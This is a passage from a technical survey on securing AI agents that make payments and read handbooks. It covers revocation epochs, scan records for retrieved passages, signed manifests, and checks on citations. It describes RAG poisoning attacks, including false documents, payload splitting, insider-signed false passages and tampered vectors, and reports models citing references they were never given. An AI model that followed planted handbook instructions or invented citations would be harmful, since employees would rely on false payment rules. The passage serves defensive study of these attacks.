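A payment from another department's budget uses a different scope and can run at the same time. The guarantee holds only if the declarations are complete. If the payment tool's declaration leaves out the department's budget, MasuGate won't lock that budget. An administrator's script that changes the budget without going through MasuGate also breaks the guarantee.

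Locking a budget for a few milliseconds is reasonable, but an approval may take hours. Peng and Wu compare three ways to handle the wait:

| Method | While the employee decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Revalidate | Other payments can use the budget, and MasuGate checks again after the approval | The approved payment may no longer fit |
| Hold | Other payments from the same budget wait | One slow approver delays them all |
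| Reserve | MasuGate sets aside 20 euros, and other payments can use the rest | Nobody else can use the 20 euros until the employee decides |

In the first test, 256 simultaneous transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. A simple check before each transfer let through 79 on average. Cedar, a policy engine, let through 81 when the caller supplied the spending total with the request. MasuGate let through exactly 50.

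In the second test, a competing transfer used the budget while an approval was pending. Revalidation prevented overspending but lost every pending approval. Holds and reservations lost none, but they slowed the prototype under heavy load. With 64 teams, 18.0% of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second approval period under revalidation, compared with 12.4% under reservations and 7.5% under holds.

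A third test simulated purchasing by many agents that shared budgets and stock. With Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an average of 71.6 purchases went through, of which 12.6 relied on outdated state. MasuGate completed an average of 70.6, none of which relied on outdated state. The toolkit's cost guard enforced the daily cost limit because it checked and updated that total in one step. But the team budgets and stock were in a separate database, which could change between the toolkit's decision and the purchase.

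All these tests used scripts instead of language models. Scripts are reasonable for testing simultaneous access, but Peng and Wu chose how often the calls would conflict, so the failure rates don't predict those of a real company. Reservations suit the accounts department best, because money is easy to set aside and an approval that fails at the last moment wastes the employee's time.

### Revoking approvals with an epoch

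A company that discovers a compromised agent may want to cancel every unused approval at once. It can do so with an epoch, a counter that only goes up. Each approval records the epoch at the time it was granted, and the executor refuses any approval whose epoch is no longer current. Raising the counter by one cancels all older approvals without a list of them.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an executor for cloud systems that checks both the policy version and a global revocation epoch. It rejected every request in 1,000 tests with an outdated policy version and another 1,000 with an outdated epoch.

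Revocation wasn't immediate, because each copy of the executor fetched the current epoch from a central service only every five seconds. After He and Yu raised the epoch, the executor took an average of 2.6 seconds and at most 5.2 seconds to refuse all the old approvals. If the executor can't reach the central service, it keeps using its saved value for up to five seconds and then refuses everything. This prevents an attacker from keeping old approvals valid by cutting the connection, but an outage of the service also stops all payments.

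A global epoch suits emergencies. For routine changes, Shajari proposes raising an agent's epoch only when the agent's actual authority changes. In one example, an agent's order enters a queue under epoch 41. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit and raises the epoch to 42, so the executor rejects the queued order. The policy itself hasn't changed, so a check of its digest alone would have accepted the order. Changes that affect only particular actions get a separate version number, so they don't cancel the agent's other approvals.

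### Restrictions, relaxations and rollbacks

There is a good case for applying restrictions at once and reviewing relaxations first. If p13 lowers a limit because of suspected fraud, the company remains exposed until the change takes effect, whereas a day's delay in raising a limit is usually only an inconvenience. An attacker who has taken over an administrator's account would also gain more from relaxing the rules than from tightening them.

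Let *A*(*p*) be the set of calls that policy *p* allows. Then p13 is purely a restriction if

*A*(p13) ⊆ *A*(p12).

Many policy changes are mixed, meaning that they forbid some actions and newly allow others. A new policy might lower the payment limit but allow payments to another country. Shajari describes a system called *Earned Authority* that lets an agent's authority shrink freely but requires evidence before it expands or changes in this mixed way. The company could also split the change, applying the lower limit immediately and holding back the new country for review.

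A reviewer needs to know what the new policy would do, which is often hard to tell from its text. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend running stored test cases through the old and new policies and comparing the decisions. The reviewer can then inspect every case where the decision changes to allow, deny or send to a person. Their design also supports a shadow mode, which lets a company try out a new rule before activating it.

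Immediate restrictions can do damage too. A mistaken limit of zero would stop every payment, and a restriction imposed halfway through a task could leave an invoice paid but missing from the accounts. Someone should therefore review restrictions soon after they take effect.

Rollbacks show why the executor needs an epoch as well as a policy digest. Suppose p13 contains a mistake and the company restores p12 at 14:30:

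| Time | Event | Policy digest | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The employee approves the 20-euro payment | Digest of p12 | 41 |
| 14:10 | The company activates p13 | Digest of p13 | 42 |
| 14:30 | The company restores p12 | Digest of p12 | 43 |

If the call reaches the executor at 14:40, the policy digest matches the one in the approval record. But while p13 was in force, an employee may have assumed the old approval was void and paid V-17 by hand. Accepting the old approval would then pay the invoice twice. The epoch prevents this because 41 doesn't match 43.

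Bhadane and colleagues apply the same principle to every fact behind a decision. Their controller keeps an append-only log, and any relevant change permanently invalidates the earlier allowance, even if the old value returns. The controller can still issue a new allowance after a fresh evaluation.

The company must store the epoch separately from anything it might roll back. If restoring a database backup also returns the epoch to 41, the old approvals become valid again, as used approvals did in Kodathala and colleagues' restored runs.

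### Between the last check and the payment

The policy could still change before the payment takes effect, however late the executor checks it. For example, the executor might confirm p12 just before 14:10 and send the payment just after p13 becomes active.

When the policy and the payment records are in the same database, the database can check the policy version and make the payment in one indivisible step. Lyu and colleagues tested this by changing a refund policy after the last check but before the refund. When the database rechecked only the order version, all 100 refunds went through. When it also rechecked the policy version, it rejected all 100. They repeated a single planned sequence, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate how often a policy changes between the last check and the refund.

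Most payments go to an outside bank, which can't check the company's policy version. Bhadane and colleagues therefore combine the final check and the sending of the request into a single step, so the policy can't change in between. This guarantees that the policy permitted the payment when the executor sent it, but the facts can still change before the bank finishes. This happened with the one harmful action their design didn't stop in the replay, and the system had to compensate for it afterwards.

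For outside services, Peng and Wu suggest reserving the budget first, then recording the intended payment and sending it with an idempotency key. Once the company knows the result, it can deduct the reserved money or release it. If the result remains unclear, the money stays reserved. They leave designing and testing this procedure to future work.

Temporary credentials can make the gap much longer. He and Yu's executor issues a new credential for each approved action, which lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes and 900 seconds on Amazon's cloud. Raising the epoch stops the executor from issuing new credentials but doesn't cancel existing ones. An Amazon credential issued just before a revocation could therefore remain valid for another 15 minutes, although its restrictions limit what anyone could do with it.

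## How is a retrieved passage tied to its scan?

Anyone who can change the payments handbook can influence the payments that the accounts agent proposes. Many systems scan documents for hidden instructions before a model reads them, but the text may change in between. A digest can tie each scan to the exact text it covered.

### From document to prompt

The usual way to give a model outside knowledge is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a store of documents and adds what it finds to the model's context. The text can change at every step:

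| Step | What the system does | What can change after a scan |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Extracts the text from a file | A second extraction may give different text |
| Split | Cuts the text into passages | New settings move the boundaries |
| Index | Stores each passage with a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning | Someone may edit the stored passage |
| Retrieve | Finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's | The store may return an old version |
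| Assemble the prompt | Puts the passages into a template with the question | Code may clean or shorten the passages, or add titles |

Research on defences has mostly looked at stages after the document store. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences. In 42 of the attack papers, the attacker starts by planting content before retrieval, but only four of the defence papers focus mainly on protecting the document store.

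### The scan record

A scan record is the stored result of checking one passage. It names the passage's digest, the scanner version and the verdict. Suppose passage 12 of the handbook, version 7, reads: "An accounts employee may approve invoices of up to 50 euros. Larger invoices go to the finance director." The scanner finds no hidden instructions, so trusted code stores a record with the verdict "pass". When the agent later asks about small invoices, trusted code checks the record while assembling the prompt:

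```
for id in retrieve(question):
    text = load(id)
    record = load_scan(id)
    if record is missing: withhold
    if SHA256(text) != record.digest: withhold
    if record.document_version != current_version(id): withhold
    if record.scanner != current_scanner: withhold
    if record.verdict is not PASS: withhold
    add text to the context
```

As with supplier records, the code must use the same copy of the text that it checked.

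If someone changes "50 euros" to "5,000 euros" in the store, the digest no longer matches, so the model never sees the altered rule. A scanner for hidden instructions might have passed the new text, because it reads like any other rule. So after a mismatch, the system should ask the person who maintains the handbook whether the change was intentional, rather than scan the passage again and accept it if it passes.

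The version check covers a different case, in which someone restores an old passage. For example, version 6 of the handbook might have set the limit at 200 euros and also passed its scan. If the system looked up records by digest alone, it would still find a valid record for the restored passage. *RAGOps* (2025), a guide to running RAG systems, recommends archiving old versions and replacing them in the live store, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove the need for the check.

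Withholding a passage can also do harm, because it leaves the agent with no rule for small invoices. The system should tell the agent that a passage is missing, so that it asks an employee instead of guessing. Otherwise, an attacker could remove any rule from the agent's view by damaging the stored copy. The scan records need the same protection as approval records.

### Changes in extraction and splitting

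Many hash mismatches occur without an attack. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a document pipeline that records a hash at every stage. One source of variation was optical character recognition (OCR), which the pipeline uses to read scanned pages. When the OCR servers handled 16 documents at once in their ordinary configuration, the extracted text changed for 13 of 42 documents. Text that the pipeline read directly from the file never changed.

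Suzuki fixed this by configuring the servers so that a page's result didn't depend on which other pages they were processing. Every hash then matched across repeated runs on the same type of graphics processor. If a company only needs its scan records to match, it is simpler to extract the text once, store it, and scan the stored copy.

Splitting causes larger changes because products use different defaults. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) lists several in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Google's RAG Engine uses 1,024-token passages with a 256-token overlap, while Microsoft recommends 512-token passages with a 25% overlap for Azure AI Search. A 10,000-token handbook would become 13 passages under Google's settings and 26 under Microsoft's, and none of the old digests would match.

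Even with fixed splitting settings, adding a sentence near the beginning of a document can move every later chunk boundary, so chunks of unchanged text no longer match the hashes recorded at scan time. Splitting at headings avoids most of these false mismatches, because an edit to one section doesn't move the boundaries in the others.

The scanner should check passages as the model will read them, rather than apply one result for the whole document to every passage, because a passage can mean something different on its own. Suppose one passage in a handbook ends with "The following practice is forbidden" and the next begins with "Pay urgent invoices first and request approval afterwards". A scan of the whole handbook would treat the second sentence as describing a forbidden practice, but a model that retrieves only the second passage would read it as an instruction.

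### Cleaning, templates and titles

Systems often clean text before using it. The test pipeline in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in web content, can remove hidden page elements and apply NFKC, the Unicode rule that turns "10²" into "102". If cleaning changes the text after the scan, the digest of the cleaned text won't match the record. Hashing the uncleaned text at both points would make the digests match, but the model would read text that hadn't been scanned. The system should clean the text first, scan and hash the result, and then leave it unchanged.

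Shortening a passage to fit the context also changes its digest. The prompt assembler should drop whole passages instead of shortening them, because shortening passage 12 could remove its sentence about the finance director.

A template usually adds a label such as "Source: Payments handbook, section 4". The fixed words come from trusted code, but the title comes from the document, and an attacker can put an instruction there as easily as in the body. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* reads the title and description fields inside image files for this reason. The scanner should check every field that will enter the prompt, and the digest should cover them together:

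*d* = SHA-256(Canon(document, version, position, title, text))

As before, Canon writes the fields in canonical form. Other metadata belongs in the digest if it affects how the model treats the passage. For example, changing a label from "superseded" to "current" could lead the model to apply an old payment limit, even though the text of the rule is unchanged.

### Harmful text spread over several passages

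Two passages can each pass a scan but form a harmful instruction when combined. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) calls this payload splitting and gives the example of a hiring agent that combines fragments from different sections of a CV. Every digest still matches, because the passages have not changed since they were scanned.

Overlap between passages helps when a boundary cuts an instruction in two. With an overlap of 128 tokens, any stretch of up to 128 tokens appears whole in at least one passage. Overlap doesn't help when the parts of an instruction are far apart or come from different documents.

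Scanning every combination of passages in advance isn't practical. A handbook with only 40 passages has 658,008 possible sets of five, even ignoring their order. The system can instead scan the assembled context just before the model reads it, which adds one scan per question. Scanning single passages in advance is still worthwhile, because it keeps most harmful text out of the store without slowing questions.

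### Document manifests and hash trees

A scan record shows that a scanner passed some text, but not that the company wanted the text in its handbook. A document manifest lists the approved documents with a digest for each, and is usually signed by whoever is responsible for the collection. The system can then reject a document that isn't on the list, even if it passes every scan.

A manifest can also list passages, and for a large collection it may use a hash tree, often called a Merkle tree. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups* (2025) gives the standard construction, in which each leaf is the hash of one item and every other node is the hash of its children joined together. For four passages with digests *h*₁ to *h*₄:

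*n*₁₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂)  
*n*₃₄ = H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)  
root = H(*n*₁₂ ‖ *n*₃₄)

The symbol ‖ means "joined to". The publisher signs only the root. To check passage 3, the prompt assembler needs the passage, *h*₄, *n*₁₂ and the signed root. It computes *h*₃ from the text, hashes it with *h*₄, hashes the result with *n*₁₂, and compares the final hash with the signed root. Each check in a collection of *n* passages needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ extra hashes, which is ten for 1,024 passages.

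The tree has to distinguish leaves from internal nodes. Otherwise, someone could present *h*₁ ‖ *h*₂ as the text of a passage, and its hash would match the genuine node *n*₁₂. The audit log in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) prevents this by hashing leaves and internal nodes in separate domains, for example with a different prefix for each. The log also signs the number of leaves, because it repeats the last node when a level has an odd number of them. Without the count, a list of three items would have the same signed root as a list of four in which the last two were identical.

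Each leaf should cover more than the passage's text. In *MerkleSpeech* (2026), a system for verifying speech recordings, a leaf includes the recording's identifier, the segment's position and the processing settings. Doing the same for passages prevents anyone from moving a genuine passage into a different document or version.

*Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) also describes the consistency proof, which shows that a newer tree only adds entries to an older one. An auditor can use it on a log of admitted documents to confirm that nobody has deleted an admission. The accounts department's handbook is small enough for a plain signed list.

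### Text derived from an excluded document

A manifest can keep a document's passages out of the prompt while text derived from the same document still gets in. Yingyan He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, found this in LightRAG, an open-source RAG system, using official guidance on UK building regulations. When LightRAG indexes documents, a language model picks out things they mention, such as an escape stair, and describes them and how they are related. LightRAG stores these descriptions in a graph, and both passages and descriptions can enter the prompt.

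For the main defence test, Yingyan He added 360 false documents aimed at 72 questions and asked each question three times. An attack counted as successful only if the answer gave the false value, omitted the true one and wasn't a refusal. One defence, a filter, ranked passages partly by whether their document and its hash were in the manifest. Another, a model, withheld an answer unless the cited text supported it.

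| Defence | Successful attacks | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.74% | 0% | 42.1% |
| Manifest filter | 2.31% | 0% | 85.7% |
| Answer check | 4.63% | 72.2% | 4.6% |
| Manifest filter and answer check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% |

The manifest filter was much more useful than the answer check, which stopped attacks mainly by refusing to answer. In another run with all the defences on, none of the 2,876 passages that reached the model came from a false document. The filter's other settings still had to be chosen carefully, because a variant that compared search results differently cut accuracy on a clean collection by 32 percentage points.

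Five of 216 attacks succeeded despite the filter, and none of the five answers cited a false passage. Yingyan He captured the full prompts for two similar cases from a later run and found the false claim in the graph descriptions in both.

A second experiment used a genuine amendment to the fire-safety guidance and 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered three questions correctly without the amendment, 17 with the amendment in the index but not in the manifest, and 16 with it in both. The filter should have kept the unregistered amendment out of the prompt, but the amendment's distinctive wording appeared there in 14 of the 16 questions where Yingyan He could measure this, always through the graph descriptions and never through a passage.

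The experiments used one system and a small, curated collection, so the attack rates may not apply to other systems or collections. The path through the descriptions is a more general problem, since it can exist in any system that writes summaries, translations or notes from its documents.

Yingyan He recommends checking the manifest before indexing, so that an excluded document never produces descriptions. This doesn't deal with a document that the company removes later. For that, each piece of derived text needs a record of the digests of all its sources as well as its own scan record. If *D* is the set of those sources and *M* the current manifest, the system should use the derived text only if

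*D* ⊆ *M*.

Removing one source then withholds every description that drew on it until the system writes a new one from the remaining sources.

### False passages with a valid signature

A manifest can be trusted only as far as the people who issue it and the keys used to sign it. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) studied signed manifests on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer, running an offline question-answering system. Its documents came in packs, each with a signed manifest of SHA-256 hashes. The device rejected a pack with an altered passage and one with an edited manifest. Checking a pack of 950 passages took about 4.4 milliseconds, while computing the passages' vectors took 29 minutes.

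Signatures and hashes alone were not enough to keep out old or unsuitable packs. Of nine invalid updates, the basic check rejected three and accepted six:

- an older pack
- a reissue of the current version
- an expired pack
- a pack built for a different embedding model, the model that computes the vectors
- a pack signed with a revoked key
- a pack signed with a revoked key whose manifest named the current key

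A stricter check of version numbers, expiry dates, revoked keys and compatibility rejected all nine packs and took about the same time. The original code for this check had accepted the last pack on the list because it verified the signature with any trusted key but checked revocation for the key named in the manifest. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the fault in review and fixed it by using the named key for both steps.

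The researchers then tested false content with a valid signature. They chose 30 questions that the model had answered correctly, wrote five false passages for each, and signed the new pack with the publisher's current key. The device accepted the pack, and correct answers fell from 30 to none. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15, and gave a different answer to one.

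Two further checks together reduced the successful attacks only from 14 to 13. One looked for the answer's exact words in the retrieved passages, and the other used a model to judge whether a passage supported the answer. The planted answers passed because the false passages supported them. The study used a small model and 30 hand-picked questions, so its attack success rate is weak evidence about larger systems, but a signature would be no better at detecting a false passage in those systems.

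Patil (2026) proves in *RAGShield* that if a defence checks only signatures, an insider with a valid signing key succeeds exactly as often as with no defence. In the proof, the insider changes a number and signs the new document, and the check admits it.

Patil instead compares the numbers in a document with the same numbers in other sources. In a test, this method detected all 430 altered amounts from US tax publications. But it detected only 69.1% of attacks by someone who knew how it worked and wrote amounts in forms its patterns might not recognise. It also requires a correct, independent source. The accounts department has one, because the payment limit in the handbook should match the limit in the policy engine.

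Requiring more than one signature makes an insider attack harder. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) describes a pack design in which one key can add passages, but several editors must sign a change to an existing passage. An insider with that key could still add a passage that contradicts an existing one, so the company may want to require a second signature for additions too.

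### A correct passage with the wrong vector

A passage's digest covers its text but not the vector the system uses to retrieve it. If someone replaces the vector of a passage on travel expenses, that passage could appear first when the agent searches for the rule on small invoices. Its text would still match the scan record, and the agent might never see the correct rule.

Signing the vectors doesn't prove that they represent the text. A verifier can compute each vector again, but small differences between computers mean that honest vectors rarely match exactly, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance. *Signed but Steerable* shows how much this concedes. Let *θ*₁ be the angle between the question and the correct passage, and *θ*₂ the angle between the question and the nearest other passage. An attacker who may turn a vector by an angle *α* can put the other passage first if

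*θ*₂ − *θ*₁ < *α*.

These gaps are often tiny. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set one tolerance by comparing the vectors from an ordinary embedding model with those from a compressed version of it. Under that tolerance, an attacker could have changed the top result for 98% to 100% of questions. In a test on the Raspberry Pi, correct answers fell from 75% to 39%. For stores that compress vectors into short codes, they propose comparing the codes, allowing a difference only where the verifier's own calculation is borderline, and then storing the verifier's codes. A company with an ordinary server can instead compute all the vectors itself from the scanned text.

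Comparing vectors is also no substitute for comparing digests. Patil changed a tax deduction in a passage from $15,000 to $65,000 and found that the vectors of the two versions had a similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The SHA-256 digests of the two versions would not match.

### How long new documents wait

If every passage needs a passing scan record, a new document is unavailable until its scan finishes. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay in a store that receives new documents continuously. Scanning documents before making them available delayed clean ones by 0.62 seconds when the scanner kept up and by 6.3 seconds when it had a backlog.

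Their alternative makes a document available within three milliseconds but hides it if it hasn't passed its scan by a deadline. The time for which an unscanned document is available is then at most

*T* + *δ*,

where *T* is the time allowed and *δ* is how long the system takes to hide the document. This bound holds only if the timer runs separately from the scanner's queue. When the two shared a queue with a heavy backlog, documents stayed available for 50 times as long as intended.

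Xu, Zhou and colleagues added malicious documents to a collection of old newsgroup posts while the scanner was running behind. With no deadline for scanning, the system retrieved malicious documents 34 times in a typical run. Hiding documents that had not been scanned within one second reduced this to seven, and scanning documents before making them retrievable reduced it to zero. The one-second deadline also hid clean documents whose scans were late, typically for 5.3 seconds.

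An accounts department should scan first. Its handbook changes a few times a year, and nobody will notice a delay of six seconds, or even of a day if a person also reviews the change. Provisional access makes more sense for something like a live news service, where a late document is of little use and a wrong answer does less damage than a wrong payment.

Neither policy helps if the scanner makes a mistake. The detector that Xu, Zhou and colleagues tested recognised 125 of 128 malicious documents of the kind it was designed for, but only 4 of 64 malicious documents of a different kind. It also wrongly rejected 65 of 320 clean documents. The malicious documents it missed remained available until the end of the test.

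When the scanner's rules change, the same choice arises for every passage in the store, because all the old records list an outdated scanner version. This detector took about 26 milliseconds per document, so one copy would take roughly 44 minutes to scan 100,000 documents, and a scanner based on a large language model could take much longer. If the rules changed because of a known attack, the system should withhold each passage until it passes the new scan. For a routine update, it can accept the old results until a fixed deadline and rescan the most frequently retrieved passages first.

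When a scan finds a malicious document that earlier rules had passed, the company has to decide what else to remove. Xu, Zhou and colleagues store each document's source, batch and version with its vector, which lets an operator hide related documents together. In their test, removing everything from the same source caught all the malicious documents but also removed clean ones, with a collateral removal rate of about 83%. Removing only the same batch reduced this rate to 43%, and removing only the affected documents reduced it to zero. That last option works only if the company knows exactly which documents the attacker wrote, so removing the whole source is safer when a supplier's account has been compromised.

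## How can citations be limited to scanned passages?

Scan records control which handbook passages the accounts agent reads, but not what it cites. A model can cite a section that doesn't exist or misquote a real one, and an employee who sees a source next to a payment rule may assume the rule is genuine. Trusted code can catch both errors by checking each citation against its record of the passages it gave the model.

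### Issued sets

When trusted code adds an admitted passage to the context, it labels the passage with an identifier and saves that identifier with the passage's digest. The identifiers saved during a session form the issued set. The model must support its answer with citations, each containing an identifier and a short quotation. Trusted code then checks the answer before anyone sees it:

```
if answer.citations is empty: reject
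for citation in answer.citations:
    if citation.id not in issued: reject
    text = load(citation.id)
    if SHA256(text) != issued[citation.id].digest: reject
    if citation.quote not in text: reject
```

Suppose an employee asks who may approve an invoice for 20 euros, and the system issues two handbook passages, `H12` and `H13`. `H12` is passage 12 from the scanning example: "An accounts employee may approve invoices of up to 50 euros. Larger invoices go to the finance director."

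| Citation | Identifier | Quotation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | `H12` | "An accounts employee may approve invoices of up to 50 euros." | Accept |
| Invented | `H31` | "Employees may approve any invoice from a regular supplier." | Reject, because the system never issued `H31` |
| Altered quotation | `H12` | "An accounts employee may approve invoices of up to 500 euros." | Reject, because `H12` doesn't contain these words |

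The system should reject `H31` even if the handbook has a passage 31, because the agent hasn't received that passage in this session.

*The Other Half of Workflow Portability* (Islam and Thain, 2026) describes a narrower rule. Its system reads a supercomputing centre's documentation and fills in a form about how to use the centre. It accepts a citation only if the cited text came from material retrieved for that field. If a proposed value still fails after one attempt at correction, the system discards it. All 5,592 citations accepted in 108 runs pointed to real text containing the quoted words. Still, 0.8% to 4.3% of the completed fields were wrong, depending on the centre, though some of those values came from measurements rather than documents.

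### GlucoAgent's evidence references

Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GlucoAgent*, apply an issued set to programs instead of passages. In their system, a language model forecasts a person's blood glucose by writing and running Python programs on that person's data. It then submits the forecast with a reason and references to the programs that support it. After each successful program, trusted code gives the model a reference of the form

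python:*k*:sha256:*h*

where *k* is the program's number in the session. The digest *h* covers the details of the forecasting case, the program's exact source code and its result. Trusted code also saves the reference in the issued set.

Sun and colleagues ran the system with Claude Opus 5 on 576 forecast origins, the points in time from which it had to forecast. The code rejected 39 submissions from 24 origins, 38 for citing a reference it had never issued and one for citing the same reference twice. The model received an error message each time and later submitted successfully for all 24 origins.

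Checking that a reference is in the issued set catches invented ones, and would work just as well if the references were plain numbers. The digest ties a real reference to its content, so if someone later attaches the reference to a different program or a different person's case, an auditor who recomputes the digest will find a mismatch. The digest is most useful for checking stored records after the session, because during the session the membership check would also reject a reference from another case.

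The 38 rejections may include copying mistakes as well as invented references, since the model had to reproduce a 64-character digest. A system can avoid such mistakes by giving the model a short label such as `H12` and keeping the digest in trusted storage. The resubmissions that passed may still cite programs that don't support the model's reasons, because the check accepts any issued reference.

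### Exact and normalised quotations

Exact matching accepts a quotation only if the passage contains the same characters in the same order. This can reject genuine quotations when the passage comes from a PDF. *ResearchQA* (2026), a test of question answering on scientific papers, found that text extraction adds hyphens at line breaks and spaces inside words. Its matcher therefore normalises both the quotation and the source before comparing them. The alternative, comparing their meanings using vectors, could accept an invented quotation on the right topic.

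Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, divide matches into six tiers. GRACE is a dataset of 1,915 questions about Canadian federal law, with model-written answers that quote the statutes. The model often joined the opening words of a provision to a later subparagraph and left out the text between them. Lawyers do this too, but a simple search for the whole quotation would fail. Applied to `H12`, the tiers work as follows:

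| Tier | What has to match | Example quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every character | `Larger invoices go to the finance director.` |
| Normalised | Everything except spacing and marks for bold or italics | `Larger invoices go to the *finance director*.` |
| Cleaned | As above, also ignoring quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation | `Larger invoices go to the "finance director".` |
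| Assembled | Every fragment, though the fragments may be apart in the source | `An accounts employee may approve … Larger invoices` |
| Partial | At least half of the fragments | `An accounts employee may approve … all invoices from V-17` |
| Unsupported | None of the above | `An accounts employee may approve invoices of up to 500 euros.` |

Xu, Huo and colleagues removed only the questions with quotations in the bottom two tiers. This choice is risky for a payments handbook, because the assembled example reverses the rule using only words from the passage. An accounts system should require a separate citation for each fragment and show the employee the whole passage.

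Xu, Huo and colleagues also trained a small model on the dataset and checked its quotations. When the model had the statute, 68.9% of its quotations matched exactly or after normalising spaces. Accepting reformatted and assembled quotations raised this to 80.2%. When the model didn't have the statute, 83.2% of the quotations it produced weren't in the text.

Quotations from stronger models can be checked with less lenient matching. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 clinical questions and required a word-for-word quotation from medical guidelines for every claim. Of Claude Opus 5's 1,065 quotations, 99.5% matched exactly and the rest matched after normalisation. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, only 44.8% matched exactly and another 23.9% matched after normalisation. With a strong model and clean text, a system can therefore require exact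 matches and still reject few quotations.

Some systems use fuzzy matching, which accepts a quotation if it's similar enough to the source. This is dangerous for payment rules because a small change in the text can be a large change in the amount. Python's standard text comparison gives the versions of the first sentence with 50 and 500 euros a similarity of 0.99 out of 1. The thresholds in use are far lower:

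- *mimeo* (2026), which turns experts' public writing into instructions for agents, tries an exact match first and then accepts a similarity of 0.82. It accepts quotations of fewer than 20 characters without checking them, which would include "up to 5,000 euros".
- *OpenNovelty* (2026), which assesses whether research papers are original, treats a quotation as verified if its matching score exceeds 0.6.
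- *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) labels a quotation "exact" at a similarity of 0.8, so a reported rate of exact quotations can include altered ones.

### Actions with Receipts

A quotation can be genuine but attached to the wrong statement. A log might also contain the correct answer and the correct sources without recording which source belongs to which claim. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, join these records in a certificate for each claim:

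| Part of the certificate | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | Its exact words, their position in the answer and their digest |
| Evidence | The document, the passage, the start and end of the quotation, its text and its digest |
| Execution digest | A digest of every recorded step up to and including the answer, in order |
| Joint digest | A digest that ties the other parts together |

The joint digest is

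*D* = SHA-256(label ‖ *D*ₑ ‖ *h*꜀ ‖ position ‖ *H*ᵣ ‖ *H*ₘ)

where *D*ₑ is the execution digest, *h*꜀ the digest of the claim, *H*ᵣ the digest of the evidence list and *H*ₘ the digest of a manifest identifying the run and its sources. The label is a fixed string that separates these digests from other uses of SHA-256. Moving a certificate to another claim, run or document version changes at least one of the inputs.

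The checks run in this order:

1. Trusted code records the agent's steps and the answer, computes the execution digest, and then creates the certificate.
2. The verifier finds the claim at its recorded position in the saved answer and compares the words and the digest.
3. It reads the cited passage again and checks the positions, digest and quotation.
4. It recomputes the execution and joint digests, and checks the version of the source and the agent's permission to read it.
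5. A separate test judges whether the passage supports the claim.
6. A new process repeats the checks from the saved files, and another run repeats the task to see whether the steps match.

Hu and colleagues made 1,280 substitutions, such as attaching a certificate to a different claim, and the verifier detected 1,275. When they moved a certificate to another claim, the joint certificate detected 99.2% of cases, compared with 22.7% for ordinary citations and a log with a shared run number.

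The simplest of their support tests counts shared words. Let *T*(*x*) be the set of different words in text *x*, ignoring capitals and single characters. The test accepts claim *c* with passage *s* if the passage contains the whole claim, or if

|*T*(*c*) ∩ *T*(*s*)| / |*T*(*c*)| ≥ 0.5.

Suppose the agent claims, "An accounts employee may approve invoices of up to 500 euros", and quotes the sentence with the 50-euro limit. The identifier, quotation and digests are all correct. The claim has 11 different words, and all except "500" appear in the sentence. The score is therefore 10/11, or 0.91, and the test accepts a claim that raises the limit tenfold.

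Hu and colleagues' stricter test, the conflict-aware guard, also requires every number, name and date in the claim to appear in the passage. It rejects claims that conflict with the passage on any of 23 word pairs, such as "before" and "after". The guard catches the 500-euro claim. It would also reject "An accounts employee may approve this 20-euro invoice" because the passage doesn't contain the number 20, even though that claim follows from the rule. None of the pairs includes the word "not", so a claim that employees may not approve such invoices could still pass.

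Two people independently labelled 384 pairs of claims and passages, and a third settled their disagreements. Hu and colleagues then compared several tests with these labels:

| Test | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Valid certificate alone | 99.0% | 93.8% |
| Shared words | 88.5% | 32.3% |
| Model trained to judge whether one text implies another | 87.0% | 14.6% |
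| Language model as judge | 88.5% | 12.0% |
| Conflict-aware guard | 85.4% | 7.3% |

A valid certificate is therefore almost no evidence that the cited passage supports the claim. The guard did best here, but it accepted 9.4% of unsupported claims in a further test with kinds of wording not used during its development. The certificate also relies on honest recording, because a compromised recorder could write a false history and compute a correct digest of it.

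### Scanned, quoted, supported and true

A citation next to a statement can suggest four different things:

| Claim | How to check it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The source was scanned | Find a passing scan record with a matching digest | The scanner may have missed something, or the agent may misquote the source |
| The quotation is exact | Compare the characters | The quotation may leave out an important condition |
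| The passage supports the statement | Have a person or a model compare their meanings | The passage may be false or out of date |
| The statement is true | Compare it with an independent source, such as the limit in the policy engine | The independent source may also contain a mistake |

For example, "An accounts employee may approve invoices" is an exact quotation from `H12`, but it omits the limit.

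A word-for-word quotation may not fully support the claim it accompanies. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' clinical test, 98.0% of Claude Opus 5's claims had a word-for-word quotation, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Most of the others had partial support. In one case, the model recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning when to start.

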